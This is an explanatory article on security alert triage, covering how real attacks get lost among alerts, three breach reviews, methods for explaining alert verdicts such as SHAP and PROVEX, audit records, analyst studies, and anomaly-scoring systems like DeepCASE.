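# Explainable and Transparent Alert Triage: How Security Systems Can Bring Unusual Cases to Analysts Early

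## How do real attacks get lost among security alerts?

In alert triage, a person or program makes the first decision about a warning of a possible computer attack, either closing the alert as harmless, usually with no further review, or escalating it to a person for closer investigation. Large organisations receive thousands of alerts a day and employ few people to read them, so they have long left part of this decision to software, first to fixed rules and statistical models and increasingly to language models. If the software closes an alert about a real attack, the attackers may continue for weeks before anyone notices. Explainable and transparent triage is meant to limit that danger by showing analysts why a system reached its verdict (its stated judgement that an alert is malicious or benign) and what it removed from their view, and by bringing unusual cases to them early.

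### From detector to closure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks, machines and user accounts for attacks and responds to them. Some SOCs belong to the organisation they defend, and others are outside firms that serve many customers. Not every SOC has tiers, but Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues describe the usual hierarchy in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). Tier 1 analysts watch the incoming alerts and investigate them first. They pass whatever exceeds their remit or skill to Tier 2 analysts, who work out which systems the attack has reached and may block traffic or disable an account.

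An alert starts at a detector, a program that compares recorded activity with a rule or a model of normal behaviour. An intrusion detection system does this for network traffic, and antivirus software does it for the files and processes on one machine. The alerts and raw logs then go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central system that stores these records, combines them to raise further alerts, and lets analysts search them. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found much the same path in the seven security operations centres (SOCs) whose staff they interviewed. At the end of this path, an analyst weighs the alert against what they know about the network and the business, including details such as whether the customer's offices open on Fridays.

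Newcomers to the field need to distinguish three outcomes. A false positive is harmless activity that a detector flags as malicious. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. Because "drop table" is also a database command, every sale set off the alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into ordinary input. A benign trigger is an alert whose rule correctly matched activity that was legitimate in that environment. The same analyst's example was a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. Its matches are always correct, but many companies keep running old Java anyway. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack judged benign.

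A SOC can fix a false positive by improving the rule. A benign trigger comes from a rule that already works, so the SOC can only record an exception for that machine or user, and that exception also applies to an attacker who later takes over the machine. A missed attack prompts no fix at the time because it looks like every other closed alert in the records.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 alerts concern real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. A filter flags 95% of those 10 alerts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990. On average, it flags 9.5 alerts about real attacks and 499.5 others. The analyst receives about 509 flagged alerts, and under 2% of them concern real attacks.

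Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real alerts that the filter catches and *f* for the share of other alerts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is very small, the term with *f* dominates. A filter that caught all ten real alerts would raise the share of flagged alerts that are real from 1.9% to only 2.0%. Halving the rate at which it wrongly flags harmless alerts, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise that share to 3.7%. For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in a thousand.

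Stefan Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance, contrary to what people in the field had thought. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds that the false alarm rate a useful detector needs may in some cases be unattainable. Axelsson illustrates the point with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

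In the worked example, the filter does not flag 9,491 alerts. These contain 0.5 real alerts on average, or about one in 19,000. Someone who reads a few hundred of them at random will almost certainly find no missed attacks, whether or not the filter works well, so counting them requires other methods.

### What the alerts turn out to be

Real SOCs rarely publish such numbers. The best public count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, who worked with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The daily average fell from about 134,000 in the first part of that period to about 25,000 in the second (December 2020 to July 2022), after the SOC introduced automatic blocking and improved its rules. They sorted the alerts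 from the second part by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt (hostile, but failed) | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

At a base rate of 0.01%, about one in every 530 alerts flagged by the filter in the worked example would be real. Even this figure understates the difficulty of finding attacks, because a single attack can produce many alerts. The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from three attacks. A break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of them, and the second attack produced twelve. The third, in which someone mined cryptocurrency with an internal account, produced only one, on a day when the SOC's network monitor raised 24,921 alerts.

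The proportion of real alerts also depends on whether failed attempts count as real. If they do, more than a quarter of the alerts are real, and the base-rate problem largely goes away. But the SOC does not need to look at each of four million failed scans, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to call them malicious may produce more irrelevant alerts. The researchers and two SOC analysts reviewed the alert categories by hand and still could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts. These are in the "unknown" row and may include attacks that the team missed. The data come from one nine-person SOC on an unusually open research network and exclude alerts from individual machines, so the proportions will differ at other organisations.

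Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and fifteen of the eighteen said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. (The paper's introduction says that none of them considered false positives a major issue, but the results table implies that one analyst and two managers did.) Low visibility was a more common complaint, with 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers saying that they did not know every device on the network they were defending. The interviewees tuned out false positives by hand as they came across them. One manager said that he could remove all of them if asked, but "I am going to miss some of the true positives".

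Alahmadi and colleagues investigated this finding because it contradicted what researchers generally believed. They surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21, mostly in British SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine took no side. The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives, all of which the team still had to look at. When the interviewers asked further, however, participants distinguished incorrect alerts from correct but unimportant ones, and the researchers concluded that the 99% was mostly the second kind, called benign triggers.

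That may explain much of the disagreement. A SOC that regards its Java alerts as correct can truthfully report few false positives even if its analysts spend all day reviewing those alerts. The workload is the same whether the alerts are called false positives or benign triggers. The Illinois count fits this explanation, since benign triggers made up about half of all alerts, and probably more because the researchers counted only clear cases. But the evidence is not conclusive. Yang and colleagues have no separate figure for false positives in the strict sense, and both interview studies are small and recruited participants largely through personal contacts.

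### Where a case disappears

A SOC with this volume of alerts has to discard nearly all of them, at several points between the detector and the analyst. A real attack can be lost at any of these points, but the points differ in how much an investigator can recover later.

Attacks can first get lost through suppression rules, which drop alerts that match a description, such as scans from the addresses of a firm that the organisation pays to test its defences. The Illinois SOC had good reason for such rules, since outside testers set off 2.7 million alerts. But if a rule stays in place after the contract ends, whoever next controls one of those addresses can scan without analysts seeing an alert. Exceptions are also hard to keep track of. The most persistent "attacker" that Yang and colleagues found, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking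 system and had never documented. If a suppression rule drops an alert before the SIEM stores it, only the raw log remains, for as long as the organisation keeps it.

Alerts below a severity threshold stay in the SIEM, where a search will find them, but nobody sees them on the day. Attacks can also be missed when each alert is too weak on its own. In the month before the database break-in in Illinois, the attacker scanned the network on five days, and each scan raised one alert. Yang and colleagues connected these alerts to the attack only by searching a year of connection logs for the attacker's address.

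Grouping similar alerts saves reading time. Zeek, the network monitor in Illinois, summarizes a scan of 200 machines in a single alert but doesn't list the machines. The researchers could identify the machine under attack in barely half of the 14.4 million alerts. Using connection logs, they increased the number of identifiable victim addresses from about 18,000 to about 69,000. The SOC deletes those logs after two years because of their size. After that, analysts can't distinguish an alert about the one machine that mattered from the harmless alerts in the same group.

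Attacks can also go unnoticed while their alerts wait in a queue. Even with automatic blocking, the Illinois team still had about 13,760 alerts a day. If all nine members had worked every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert. Analysts can dismiss many alerts in bulk, but a case near the bottom of the list still waits, and it waits longer at night. In the SOC's longer record of attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. In the database break-in, the first alert came at 03:44 and an analyst cut off the machine at 07:11. This kind of delay is at least easy to reconstruct, because the open alert includes its arrival time.

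Automatic handling means that alerts don't wait for an analyst, but also that no analyst reads them. In Illinois, it handled 6.5 million alerts, 44.9% of the total, by blocking the source address. The SOC had designed the mechanism to be conservative, yet about two in five of these alerts were benign triggers. Such errors do little harm, but a program that closes alerts as harmless can dismiss a real attack. Triage agents (language models that search the records with tools and then close or escalate an alert) do close some alerts about real attacks. Each closed alert stays on record with a verdict and perhaps a reason, but people look at it only if something else goes wrong.

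Finally, the alert may reach a person who closes it. Alahmadi and colleagues describe alarm burnout, in which many pointless alerts make an analyst less ready to respond. Some SOCs make it worse by judging staff on the number of tickets they close. Detectors that give no reason for an alert also make it worse, and one incident responder said he could not have "high respect" for them. A person who closes an alert leaves a name, a time and usually a note, which should make this the easiest loss to review, but the note may be of little use. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a working SOC real alerts from that SOC. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The percentage is rough, since it comes from twelve people at one workplace, but it suggests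 that a reviewer who relies on closing notes will often be unable to tell a sound decision from a lucky one.

Better triage cannot help when detectors raise no alert. In the years that Yang and colleagues could match with alerts, the network monitor detected seven of eleven successful attacks. Account owners or other outside sources reported the other four, in which the intruder had typically used a valid account and done little that was visible on the network.

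### Three intrusions and their warnings

Official reviews of large breaches also show real alerts getting lost, and the harm that followed. In late 2013 attackers broke into the American retailer Target and stole about 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November the attackers installed the program for extracting the data, and a separate malware detector from FireEye raised an urgent alert about the same server. It raised more when they updated the program on 2 and 3 December. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, so the first warnings came in time to prevent the theft. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice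 on 12 December.

Target's first-level triage had worked. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, its SOC in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Target had also switched off the function that would have deleted the malware automatically, which Alahmadi and colleagues describe as common among SOCs that do not trust their detectors. Why Minneapolis did not act is still conjecture. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts often. The staff relied on press reports and expert analyses, and Target had not yet completed its own forensic examination.

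The Irish case is starker because there was almost no triage for most of it. On 18 March 2021, an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet. Eight weeks later, on 14 May, the attackers set off ransomware that encrypted systems across the country and forced hospitals to use pen and paper. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the attackers' activity had been detected several times but the HSE had never opened an investigation in response. The Irish Times reported from the review's timeline that on 31 March, antivirus software on the first infected computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use. The HSE had set the software to monitor only, and according to PwC nobody was monitoring it. The HSE had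 more than 70,000 devices and about fifteen full-time cybersecurity posts, two of them filled by students.

Warnings increased in the last days before the attack. On 12 May, a hospital passed on alerts of malicious activity, and on 13 May the HSE's antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threat events that no one had handled. That day, the same hospital and Ireland's Department of Health each stopped an attack on their own networks, so the warnings were good enough to act on. The ransomware ran at 1 a.m. on 14 May. It later encrypted the antivirus server, according to the technology news site The Stack, which damaged some of the evidence.

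In the third case, an analyst team investigated an alert that it could easily have closed. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Microsoft did not detect the intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that examined major incidents, credits the State Department's SOC with the discovery. The SOC noticed anomalies in access to the department's mail on 15 June, and the next day saw several alerts from a rule it had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The activity could have been normal, the rule had produced false positives before, and the team rated the event as moderate. It still investigated and called Microsoft that day, a Friday. By Monday it had established that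 an intruder had entered six accounts.

A system that showed people only severe alerts, or that closed whatever resembled earlier false positives, might well have hidden this one. The discovery also depended on a log of access to mailbox items, which the department could see only because it paid for Microsoft's premium licence. Even so, by the time of the discovery the attackers had been inside some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intrusion may have started before 15 May, the start date Microsoft published, since the standard practice was to keep the relevant logs for only 30 days.

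## What does it mean for alert handling to be explainable and transparent?

The State Department's analysts could investigate the "Big Yellow Taxi" alert because it reached them and, separately, because they knew which rule had raised it. An explanation covers why a system reached one particular verdict. Transparency means that people can inspect the whole handling process, including the alerts that nobody saw, the rule that removed each one, and the evidence for removing it.

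Publications define transparency and explainability differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), links transparency to what happened in a system, explainability to how the system made a decision, and interpretability to why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. In alert triage, a single "explanation" usually covers both the how and the why. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, transparency includes knowing how and why a model behaved as it did. A SOC that buys a "transparent" product should therefore ask which sense the vendor means.

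### The same attack on two servers

An invented organisation has two web servers, web-01 and web-02, which both run a common web server program called nginx. At 02:14 one September night, nginx on each machine starts bash, a shell that runs typed commands. Bash then reads the password file, /etc/passwd, which lists the user accounts. A web server rarely needs to start a shell, so an intruder may have taken control of the servers. A detector raises one alert for each machine.

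An analyst sees the alert about web-01 with an accurate explanation, but does not see the alert about web-02 because the triage agent closes it. In March, an engineer had instructed the agent to treat shells on web-02 between 2 and 3 a.m. as the work of a maintenance script. The organisation retired the script in June, but nobody removed the instruction. The analyst cleans up web-01 while the intruder stays on web-02. The system explained every alert it displayed, and better explanations would not have helped because the analyst did not know the other alert existed.

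Alert handling can also be transparent without being explainable. A SOC could list every alert with its score, the threshold and the outcome, even if the scores came from a neural network whose workings nobody can describe. An analyst could find the alert about web-02 in that list but could not learn why it received its score.

Real triage systems also close alerts that nobody sees. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) instructs its agent to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tells it that an alert it closes as harmless may receive no further human review. Other systems remove alerts even earlier. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, defines filtering as removing probably benign alerts before they reach the analysts' queue. It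 also reports that overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression rules.

### Six ways to explain one alert

If the analyst wants to know why the system flagged web-01, the simplest explanation is the rule that fired, which raises an alert when a web server process starts a command shell. The analyst can see which condition matched and check it against the log. But the rule does not show whether the activity was legitimate on this machine, which is why correct rules still produce benign triggers. It also does not show why it was written. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC* ("XAI" means explainable artificial intelligence), point out that analysts can get this context from the threat report or malware analysis behind the rule. A machine-learning model has no such document, so the analyst gets only a number showing how far the activity is from what the model treats as normal.

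Feature attribution divides that number among the alert's properties, called features. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payout among players according to their contributions. Suppose a model scores alerts from 0 to 100 using two features, the shell and the file read. The score is 10 with neither feature, 40 with only the shell, 20 with only the file read and 90 with both. Together, the features add 80 points. How many points each one adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over both orders.

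| Order | Points from the shell | Points from the file read |
|---|---|---|
| Shell first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| File read first | 90 − 20 = 70 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

The two averages add up to the full 80 points. For *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in a set *S* are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then the sum, over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*, of

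[|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, so practical software estimates the sum. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces the feature with a random value from representative data. In an example from Eriksson and Grov, a score falls to 0.1 when a random value replaces the source address, but stays at 0.6 or 0.7 when other fields are replaced. Another common method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, giving most weight to the inputs closest to the original.

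The averages hide how the features work together. In the example, the file read adds 10 points on its own and 50 after the shell, but the analyst sees only the average, 30. Attribution also doesn't show why a feature matters. In the test alert that Eriksson and Grov explained with SHAP, the top three features were a protocol field, a packet lifetime of 254 and a window size of 0, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know the normal values. Switching to another method may not help. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) describe how eight attribution methods would explain a log entry for a failed login. All eight highlight the username "admin", and seven highlight the source address. Rastogi and colleagues would prefer to tell the analyst that this address had tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" was not a valid user on this one and that the pattern matched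 a known attack campaign.

A counterfactual describes a change to the case that would have changed the verdict. If the model in the example raises an alert at 60 points, removing either feature would have prevented it, since the score would have been 20 without the shell and 40 without the file read. Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate. Here, the analyst could check whether nginx really started the shell. But an alert with many features has many counterfactuals, and someone must choose which to display. Activity may also still be harmful after a change that lowers its score. For example, an intruder who starts a shell but doesn't read the password file scores only 40 and raises no alert.

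The system can also show similar past cases and how the SOC resolved them, which helps an analyst who is new to the organisation. But these cases don't show whether the earlier verdicts were right or whether anything has changed since. On web-02, the agent closed about ninety nightly alerts between March and June, all correctly. Those alerts make the September alert look routine, although the script that caused the earlier ones no longer runs.

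Some explanations highlight a chain of events. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds such explanations to KAIROS, an existing intrusion detector that turns a machine's activity log into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each link is an event, such as a process reading a file. For every event, a neural network predicts the event type from what the two nodes have done before. The larger the prediction error, the higher the event's anomaly score. KAIROS adds up these scores over 15-minute windows, joins suspicious windows that involve the same nodes and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold.

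PROVEX then tries to identify the links that the alert depended on. It takes the 25 most anomalous events in each window and weights the surrounding links between 0 and 1 to search for a small set that is enough to reproduce the high anomaly score. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that attack, as in the invented case, nginx started bash. They then deleted individual links and ran the detector again.

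| Deleted link | Weight | Change in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx starts bash | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| bash to a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| bash to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The analyst can see how the events connect and which ones the detector relied on most. But the weights show what was unusual, which may not be malicious. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless activity, and PROVEX highlighted it in the same way. PROVEX also calculates how uncertain some of its weights are, but the final report omits these estimates. The results come from one attack on one machine. Dhanuka and Rastogi have not built the planned analyst dashboard or tested the explanations in a formal study with analysts.

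Finally, a language model can write a rationale in ordinary prose. For web-02 it might read: "nginx started a shell during the maintenance window. No outbound connections found. Benign." An analyst can read this in seconds and follow the argument for the verdict. But the rationale omits anything the agent did not look for, and it may also leave out things the agent found or contain errors. According to *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on automated incident reports, Kramer and colleagues found that summaries written entirely by language models often omit key details and introduce factual errors.

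In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe such an error by an agent they built for a large university's SOC. One alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background. The agent's draft reported this malware as if it were on the machine, although the same draft stated that a search had found no matching activity there. An analyst could catch this by reading the draft closely. It is harder to tell whether a consistent and plausible explanation of any kind reflects what determined the verdict, and researchers need separate tests for that.

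### What a transparent process records

To judge the rationale for web-02, a reviewer needs a record of how the agent reached it. A useful record might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the closed alert on web-02 |
|---|---|
| Evidence consulted | Process log; list of scheduled jobs, dated March |
| Searches that failed or returned nothing | Outbound connections, 02:14 to 02:20: no results. Recent logins: timed out |
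| Missing data sources | No firewall log for web-02 since 01:40 |
| Rule or threshold applied | Treat shells on web-02 between 2 and 3 a.m. as maintenance |
| Who changed it, when and why | An engineer added it on 4 March for a maintenance script, with no expiry date |

The rationale is correct that the agent found no outbound connections, but the agent could not have found any because the firewall log was missing. A search can come back empty because nothing happened, because the search was badly designed or because the data were missing. *SherAgent* (2026) examines nearly 200 attack investigations in which a simple language-model system failed. The model often followed wrong leads or restricted its searches unreasonably. The paper also describes logs that lack entities such as processes or files, details about an entity, or the relationships between entities. The record should therefore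 include the exact query, the period it covered and whether the source was supplying data at the time.

Banstola and colleagues' system stores every reasoning step, query and raw response, along with the model used and the version of its instructions. If an investigation runs out of time, the system stops it and reports it as failed, so nobody mistakes an unfinished search for one that found nothing. Rastogi and colleagues recommend also recording the model's configuration and training data and adding a digital signature, because explanations may appear in compliance or legal reports.

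The last two rows of the table are about decisions by people. For NIST, transparency includes who made decisions about a system, and how and when they made them. In a SOC, these decisions include every new exception and every changed threshold. SOCs do not always document them, as the forgotten test scanner in Illinois showed. Some systems also learn from analysts' past decisions which alerts to suppress, so their behaviour can change without anyone editing a rule. Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way to feed such decisions back without letting suppression drift or attackers create blind spots. An attacker might, for example, repeat a harmless-looking action until the system learns to ignore it.

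Nobody can read thousands of such records a day, so a SOC also needs summaries. A list of exceptions with the date each last closed an alert would have shown that the exception for web-02 closed nothing after June until it closed one alert in September, which would be a good reason to look at that alert. An intruder could use the same list to find exceptions that would hide their activity, so the SOC should limit who can see it. Even complete records do not show which closures were wrong. The SOC needs an audit to find those, and it can audit only the alerts that the system has kept.

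### What analysts say they want

Researchers have asked analysts much more about explanations than about suppressed alerts. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC practitioners online and interviewed 24. Nine interviewees worked in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3, which hunts for hidden threats. All participants had at least a year of SOC experience. The researchers recruited through professional forums and personal contacts and asked participants to pass the invitation on, so well-connected people may be overrepresented. The survey included pictures of dashboards with attribution scores, confidence scores and attack timelines, and some interviewees judged explanations written by a language model.

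In the interviews, analysts wanted a short summary, the suspicious indicators and a recommended next step. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". They also wanted context from their own organisation, such as the machine's importance and normal behaviour, and to see how an alert related to others. Tier 1 analysts preferred brief explanations, Tier 2 analysts wanted an account that connected events across systems, and Tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked. The researchers conclude that trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They base this on rough averages of trust levels that they assigned to interview statements, so the curve they draw is only an illustration.

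Eriksson and Grov's participants in Norway were more interested in the model. The researchers interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC, most of whom had a master's degree and considerable experience. Each saw an alert about a network scan from an ordinary rule and a similar alert from a neural network, which was shown in three ways: without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. The participants found the rule-based alert detailed and easy to understand, but strict in what it could detect. One said that SHAP and LIME showed features "I never would have thought of checking", but the participants did not think these explanations gave them enough information or control to make a decision. They also saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. Many wanted to know how the model worked in general, which surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide as many of these details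 as possible.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Twenty of the 24 people that Rastogi and colleagues interviewed worked in Tiers 1 and 2, where time is short, while the Norwegian participants were experienced and could discuss two prepared alerts at length. Both groups also valued context. When Eriksson and Grov asked what makes a good alert, participants were partly asking for transparency in their answers. They wanted to know what had triggered the alert, how the SOC had handled earlier alerts of the same type, how often the rule or model had been right, and where the sensors were, since this determines which traffic the sensors can capture.

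Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Many wanted language models to give both reasoning and sources so that they could verify the models' verdicts. Others doubted that this would protect them from errors. One analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable, and an engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong answers.

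Banstola and colleagues observed how analysts used an agent's reports. The agent first reported its lookup results as text, and in more than four weeks analysts used it for only three alerts. Analysts normally attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers had the software capture the page behind each lookup. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used the agent for 105 alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. A screenshot was better evidence that a lookup had happened because the model could make up text but could not produce an image. The comparison is weak because there were so few alerts before the change and the agent's instructions changed in the same period.

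In 26 of the 108 cases, the analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may often have been right, since they knew about harmless local habits that the agent could not look up. But anyone who later reads only the filed report will not see that there was any doubt.

These findings all concern what analysts prefer and use, and are not evidence that explanations improve decisions. Rastogi and colleagues' participants would accept explanations even from less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence, so they might also accept a wrong verdict that was well explained. The same paper reports a pilot test in which analysts handled ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. Alerts took an average of 3.3 minutes with the adapted explanations, compared with 4.1 with the basic ones, and analysts' trust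 matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64%. The paper does not state how many people took part in the pilot. Because a model can be confident and wrong, the pilot cannot show whether analysts caught more of its mistakes. Testing that requires experiments in which the researchers know the right answers.

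## How can a system recognise an unusual case?

An explanation helps only if an analyst sees the alert, and analysts see few alerts. To move unusual cases up the queue, a system needs an anomaly score, a number that measures how much a case differs from past activity. The score does not measure the probability of an attack, so a newly installed printer can easily score higher than an intruder.

### Scoring one event

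The simplest method is to count similar past events. If a share *p* of comparable past events matched the new event, its rarity is −log₂ *p*. An event that matches half of them scores 1, one that matches one in 1,000 scores about 10, and one that matches one in a million scores about 20. The logarithm is convenient because the rarities of independent events add up. An event with no precedent would have an infinite score, so programs usually add a small number to every count.

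Whether an event looks unusual depends on which past events the system compares it with. On the invented servers web-01 and web-02, bash may start hundreds of times a day because engineers and scheduled jobs use it. The start at 02:14 looks ordinary among all of these, but it may be the only time nginx has ever started a shell on web-01.

Counting works poorly when a case has many features, because almost every combination is then new. An isolation forest avoids this by measuring how easily random cuts separate a case from the rest. Take 256 logins, pick a feature at random (the hour, say, or the amount of data transferred), and split the logins at a random value. Keep splitting until each login is alone. A 3 a.m. login that transferred 40 gigabytes will usually be alone after a few cuts, while an ordinary one has many close neighbours and takes longer. The program repeats this with many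 random trees and calculates

score = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of cuts for this login and *c* is the number expected for an average one, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. A login that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76.

Another method scores a case by its reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a neural network that turns a case into a short internal code and then rebuilds the case from it. After training on harmless activity, it rebuilds familiar cases well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the original features and the rebuilt ones. If a network predicts probabilities instead, the usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. This is the rarity score with a learned prediction in place of a count. KAIROS, the detector that Dhanuka and Rastogi worked with,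 scores events by this kind of prediction error.

### Common events in a rare combination

An attack can consist of events that are each common on their own. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phishing email that gets someone to install malware. Detectors may report a link to a newly registered website, a download from a server with a self-signed certificate, a compressed program and regular connections to an outside machine. Each has an innocent explanation. A start-up may have just launched its site, a developer may be testing a server, a company may compress its software to protect it, and many programs regularly check for updates. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for all four events on the same machine.

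Their system, DeepCASE, therefore reads each event together with its context, which is up to ten earlier events on the same machine within a day. A neural network learns to predict the event from this context and gives each earlier event an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. DeepCASE predicts an event that has already happened in order to obtain these weights, which indicate which earlier events were relevant. It also searches for weights that improve the prediction. If the network still gives the actual event a probability below 0.2, DeepCASE sends the case to a person.

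DeepCASE then adds up the weights for each type of earlier event. An alert about regular outside connections might get 0.70 for a compressed program and 0.30 for a new website, while another might get 0.66 and 0.34. The differences add up to 0.08, under the limit of 0.1, so the two cases can belong to the same cluster. A cluster needs at least five cases. An analyst reads ten cases from each cluster and gives the whole cluster the highest risk level among them. DeepCASE then applies that risk level to every new case that matches the cluster, and closes the case if the level is harmless. Cases that match no cluster go to a person.

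Van Ede and colleagues simulated this process with 10.5 million events that detectors had raised at 20 organisations over five months. Three of the authors worked for Lastline, the security company whose data they used. In the first month, DeepCASE sorted 94% of two million events into 1,642 clusters. Analysts would have had to read 16,420 sample cases and about 111,000 events that fitted no cluster. Over the next four months, DeepCASE labelled 86.7% of events automatically. Counting the work of labelling new clusters and reading unmatched events, the researchers calculated that it reduced analysts' workload by 90.5% overall.

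The remaining 9.5% is still about 670,000 events, or roughly 280 a day for each organisation. The calculation also leaves out about 164,000 events that DeepCASE automatically labelled as high-risk or as attacks. Someone would presumably have to look at these, and about four in five posed no security risk.

DeepCASE rated 47 events too low, which the researchers report as less than 0.001% of cases. The percentage is so small partly because most of the 6.1 million events DeepCASE labelled automatically were harmless. The table covers only the events that carried some risk.

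| True risk level | Labelled automatically | Rated too low | Hidden from analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 663,635 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 18,640 | 32 | 32 |
| High | 3,446 | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 12,878 | 8 | 0 |

Even on this count, DeepCASE hid only about one medium-risk event in 580. (The paper's table lists 32 medium-risk events, but its text says 35, which would bring the hidden total to 38.) One hidden event was the first sign of a backdoor called Bladabindi and had no earlier events to provide context. DeepCASE did recognise another step of the same attack. But the true risk levels are less certain than the table suggests. An existing triage system had picked out about a quarter of the events as likely attacks, and the test treated the rest as harmless. If that system missed an attack, the test would count DeepCASE as correct for closing it.

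A later test of DeepCASE by another team was less favourable. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues ran it on 24.5 million alerts, collected over five weeks from the network of an educational institution. The data contained no incidents, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which raised 616 alerts, about one in 40,000 of the total. The researchers also copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data, which should have made the task easier.

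DeepCASE labelled nearly all the harmless alerts correctly. It passed nearly all the attack alerts to a person because it could not label them, and it mislabelled most of the few that it did label. Passing an attack to a person is a good outcome if the person has time to investigate, but DeepCASE also passed on many irrelevant alerts.

DeepCASE performed better when the researchers removed alerts from noisy rules, as the SOC itself later did. Its score rose from 0.50 on the unfiltered data to 0.85 with the strictest filter, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives attacks and harmless alerts equal weight. Switching off rules also removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts without DeepCASE. A SOC with untuned rules might therefore do better to start by switching off the noisy ones, although those rules would then no longer report attacks either.

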